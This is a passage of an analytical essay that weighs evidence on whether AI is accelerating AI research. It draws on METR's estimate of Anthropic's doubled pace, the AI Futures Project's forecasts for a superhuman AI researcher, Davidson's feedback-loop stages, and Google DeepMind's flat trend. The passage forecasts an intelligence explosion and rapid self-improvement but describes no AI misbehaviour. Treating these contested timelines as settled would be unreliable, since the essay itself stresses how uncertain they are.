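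An extreme case shows why the estimate isn't even lower. Suppose every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, researchers could only move the half of their time they had spent coding to the other work, so the output of both code and other work would at most double. An eightfold rise in code therefore means either that extra code can partly replace other work or that much of it is surplus. One reader of Kwa's LessWrong version gave an example of surplus code, writing that developers can now test more product ideas for less money but find good ones about as often as before. Others at METR also disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

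In Cotra's model, 2.8 times the labour makes software progress about 1.7 times as fast, which makes overall progress 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast. That is within METR's range, near the bottom. The code figure is from the second quarter of 2026, so the two could both be right if AI became much more useful over the summer. Otherwise, either the code data don't capture much of AI's contribution or something else produced part of the speed-up.

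### Earlier dates

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, took METR's estimate as a reason to move its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated that AI was speeding up AI research 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the pace in AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

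They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is roughly when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The table lists the dates their separate methods give for the superhuman researcher.

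| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising gain in research speed per index point | July or December 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's older model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

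Most of these dates rely on Anthropic's data, and some on the same staff reports, so they are less independent than they look. The earliest date also depends on unusual runs of the older model, which gave a 1.7-fold speed-up a very low probability. If the model was wrong about something else, those runs could match the speed-up for the wrong reason. Lifland and colleagues looked for such a fault but reached no strong conclusion. The earliest date also moves later if the runs must also match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, because they then have to grow more slowly.

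Growth from 1.2 to 1.7 within six months would be alarming, but it is uncertain because METR's range for the total speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3. If AI caused 80% of the speed-up, its contribution would be 1.24 at the low end, almost the same as in May, and 2.6 at the high end.

Other forecasters moved in the same direction. Patel (2026) writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade and now expects it by 2030. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and warns against treating it as the baseline. He adds that small differences in how fast an exponential speeds up can change the dates dramatically.

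### A faster pace or a stronger loop

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson of Forethought (2026) considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner, but only moderate evidence that progress will keep accelerating after that, even with a fixed stock of chips. He separates these two conclusions, which people tend to conflate. A one-time speed-up is enough for the first. Davidson divides the loop into three stages.

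In the first stage, better AI supplies more research labour. Index scores rose by only about two years' worth of earlier progress, yet the amount of labour seems to have grown very quickly, so Davidson thinks this stage is much stronger than he used to believe. But the labour figure is inferred from the doubled pace, and that inference is weaker if Tadepalli is right about research computing.

Davidson changed his mind only slightly about the second stage, which turns labour into total research effort. Progress doubled without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without such growth. But the doubling doesn't rule out a milder bottleneck that might limit progress to several times today's pace. It also doesn't show what would happen if the scale of training stopped growing and researchers lost the methods that work only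 at new scales. METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific ones.

In the third stage, research effort produces better AI. If part of the speed-up came from progress being easier than expected, a given amount of effort achieves more than Davidson had thought. A sceptic who denies that AI caused the speed-up therefore has to explain it by a stronger third stage, or by faster growth in something else, such as hiring or experiments. Davidson concludes that the loop may or may not lead to an explosion, and he is less confident of one than the AI Futures Project is.

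A faster pace would matter even if it never rose again. At the growth rates Epoch AI estimates, effective compute rises by five orders of magnitude in about three years. If those rates predate the speed-up, doubling the pace would shorten that to a year and a half, and tripling it to about a year. If five orders of magnitude separate human-level from far-superhuman AI, which nobody has established, a speed-up at the top of METR's range would alone be enough for a near-vertical rise.

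### Where the speed-up hasn't appeared

In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing and organizational investment.

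The flat trend in the October analysis is the best direct counterevidence to METR's estimate, because Google had also automated much of its coding. It fits Kwa's point that code output can grow far faster than research. It also comes from Google itself, without an outside evaluator. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, said in an interview published by The News International on 29 November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. He may have meant newer models than those in the October analysis. He gave no measurement that could replace the flat trend, so his remark weakens the October finding but doesn't overturn it.

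Anthropic may have automated the parts of research that limit its progress, while Google automated parts that don't. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers would fit a speed-up that varies by company, though METR's own explanations for the gap concern the quality of the scores.

Ramez Naam, a sceptic about AI that improves itself, had already raised the issue in September in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). His question was fair given the public record, since most of the relevant models were inside the companies and one jump at Mythos could explain the public ones. METR partly answered it six weeks later. A company that improves its models twice as fast as before has sped up a great deal, but an explosion also requires the speed to keep rising.

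Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan (2026) object on different grounds in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, arguing that people and organizations will determine how quickly AI's effects arrive. A hospital, for example, has to change its procedures, retrain its staff and decide who is liable for mistakes before a better model changes how it treats patients. They do expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it ends in superintelligence. On this view, AI's abilities could follow a steep curve while its effects on society grew gradually.

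They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks where someone can check the answer and on open-ended ones. This matters for METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks. Choosing which research problem is worth a year of work is not such a task. If progress in AI research depends increasingly on such choices, benchmark scores could rise twice as fast for a while without strengthening the loop much.

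### Four curves through the same year

A single doubling of the pace is consistent with all four kinds of growth. METR estimates that between October 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic made about as much progress as it used to make in two years. Each curve in the table starts at the old pace in October 2025 and covers exactly two years of progress at that pace by October 2026.

| What the pace does | Type of growth | Old years covered by April 2026 | Pace in October 2026 | Old years covered in the next 12 months |
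|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles at once and stays there | Exponential | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Doubles at once, then halves every year from October 2026 | S-curve | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Rises by a constant percentage | Double exponential | 0.7 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Rises 2.2-fold with every old year of progress | Hyperbola | 0.6 | 4.9 | Infinite within about three months |

The curve types describe effective compute, assuming that each old year multiplies it by the same factor. The S-curve levels off after another 2.9 old years. The hyperbola is the simplest version of compounding.

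The past year's records aren't precise enough to show which curve progress followed. Halfway through the year, the curves differ by at most 0.4 years of progress at the old pace. METR's 95% interval for the whole year's progress runs from 1.5 to 2.8 years at that pace, a range more than three times as wide.

New measurements of the pace should distinguish some of these curves fairly soon. Between October 2026 and April 2027, the exponential covers 1.0 old years, the double exponential 2.4, and the S-curve 0.8. If the benchmarks still work, the gap between the exponential and the double exponential is large enough to detect. A coming slowdown would be much harder to see, because the S-curve is so close to the exponential. The benchmarks may no longer work, since Anthropic's models already score near the top of many of them.

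Experiments on researchers could help, because they don't depend on benchmark scores. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a model-training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8. A single comparison shows only that the newer model helped more. If METR repeated the test with each new model, it could learn whether the gain per generation is growing or shrinking, at least on a task whose result can be timed.

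Testing the loop itself would also require knowing how much computing went into research at each date. With those figures, researchers could check Tadepalli's explanation and estimate Davidson's second stage. The clearest evidence would come from a period in which a company's research computing stayed flat while its AI kept improving. If the pace of research kept rising during that period, it would mean that better software was more than offsetting the growing difficulty of the research, which is what $r$ above 1 requires.
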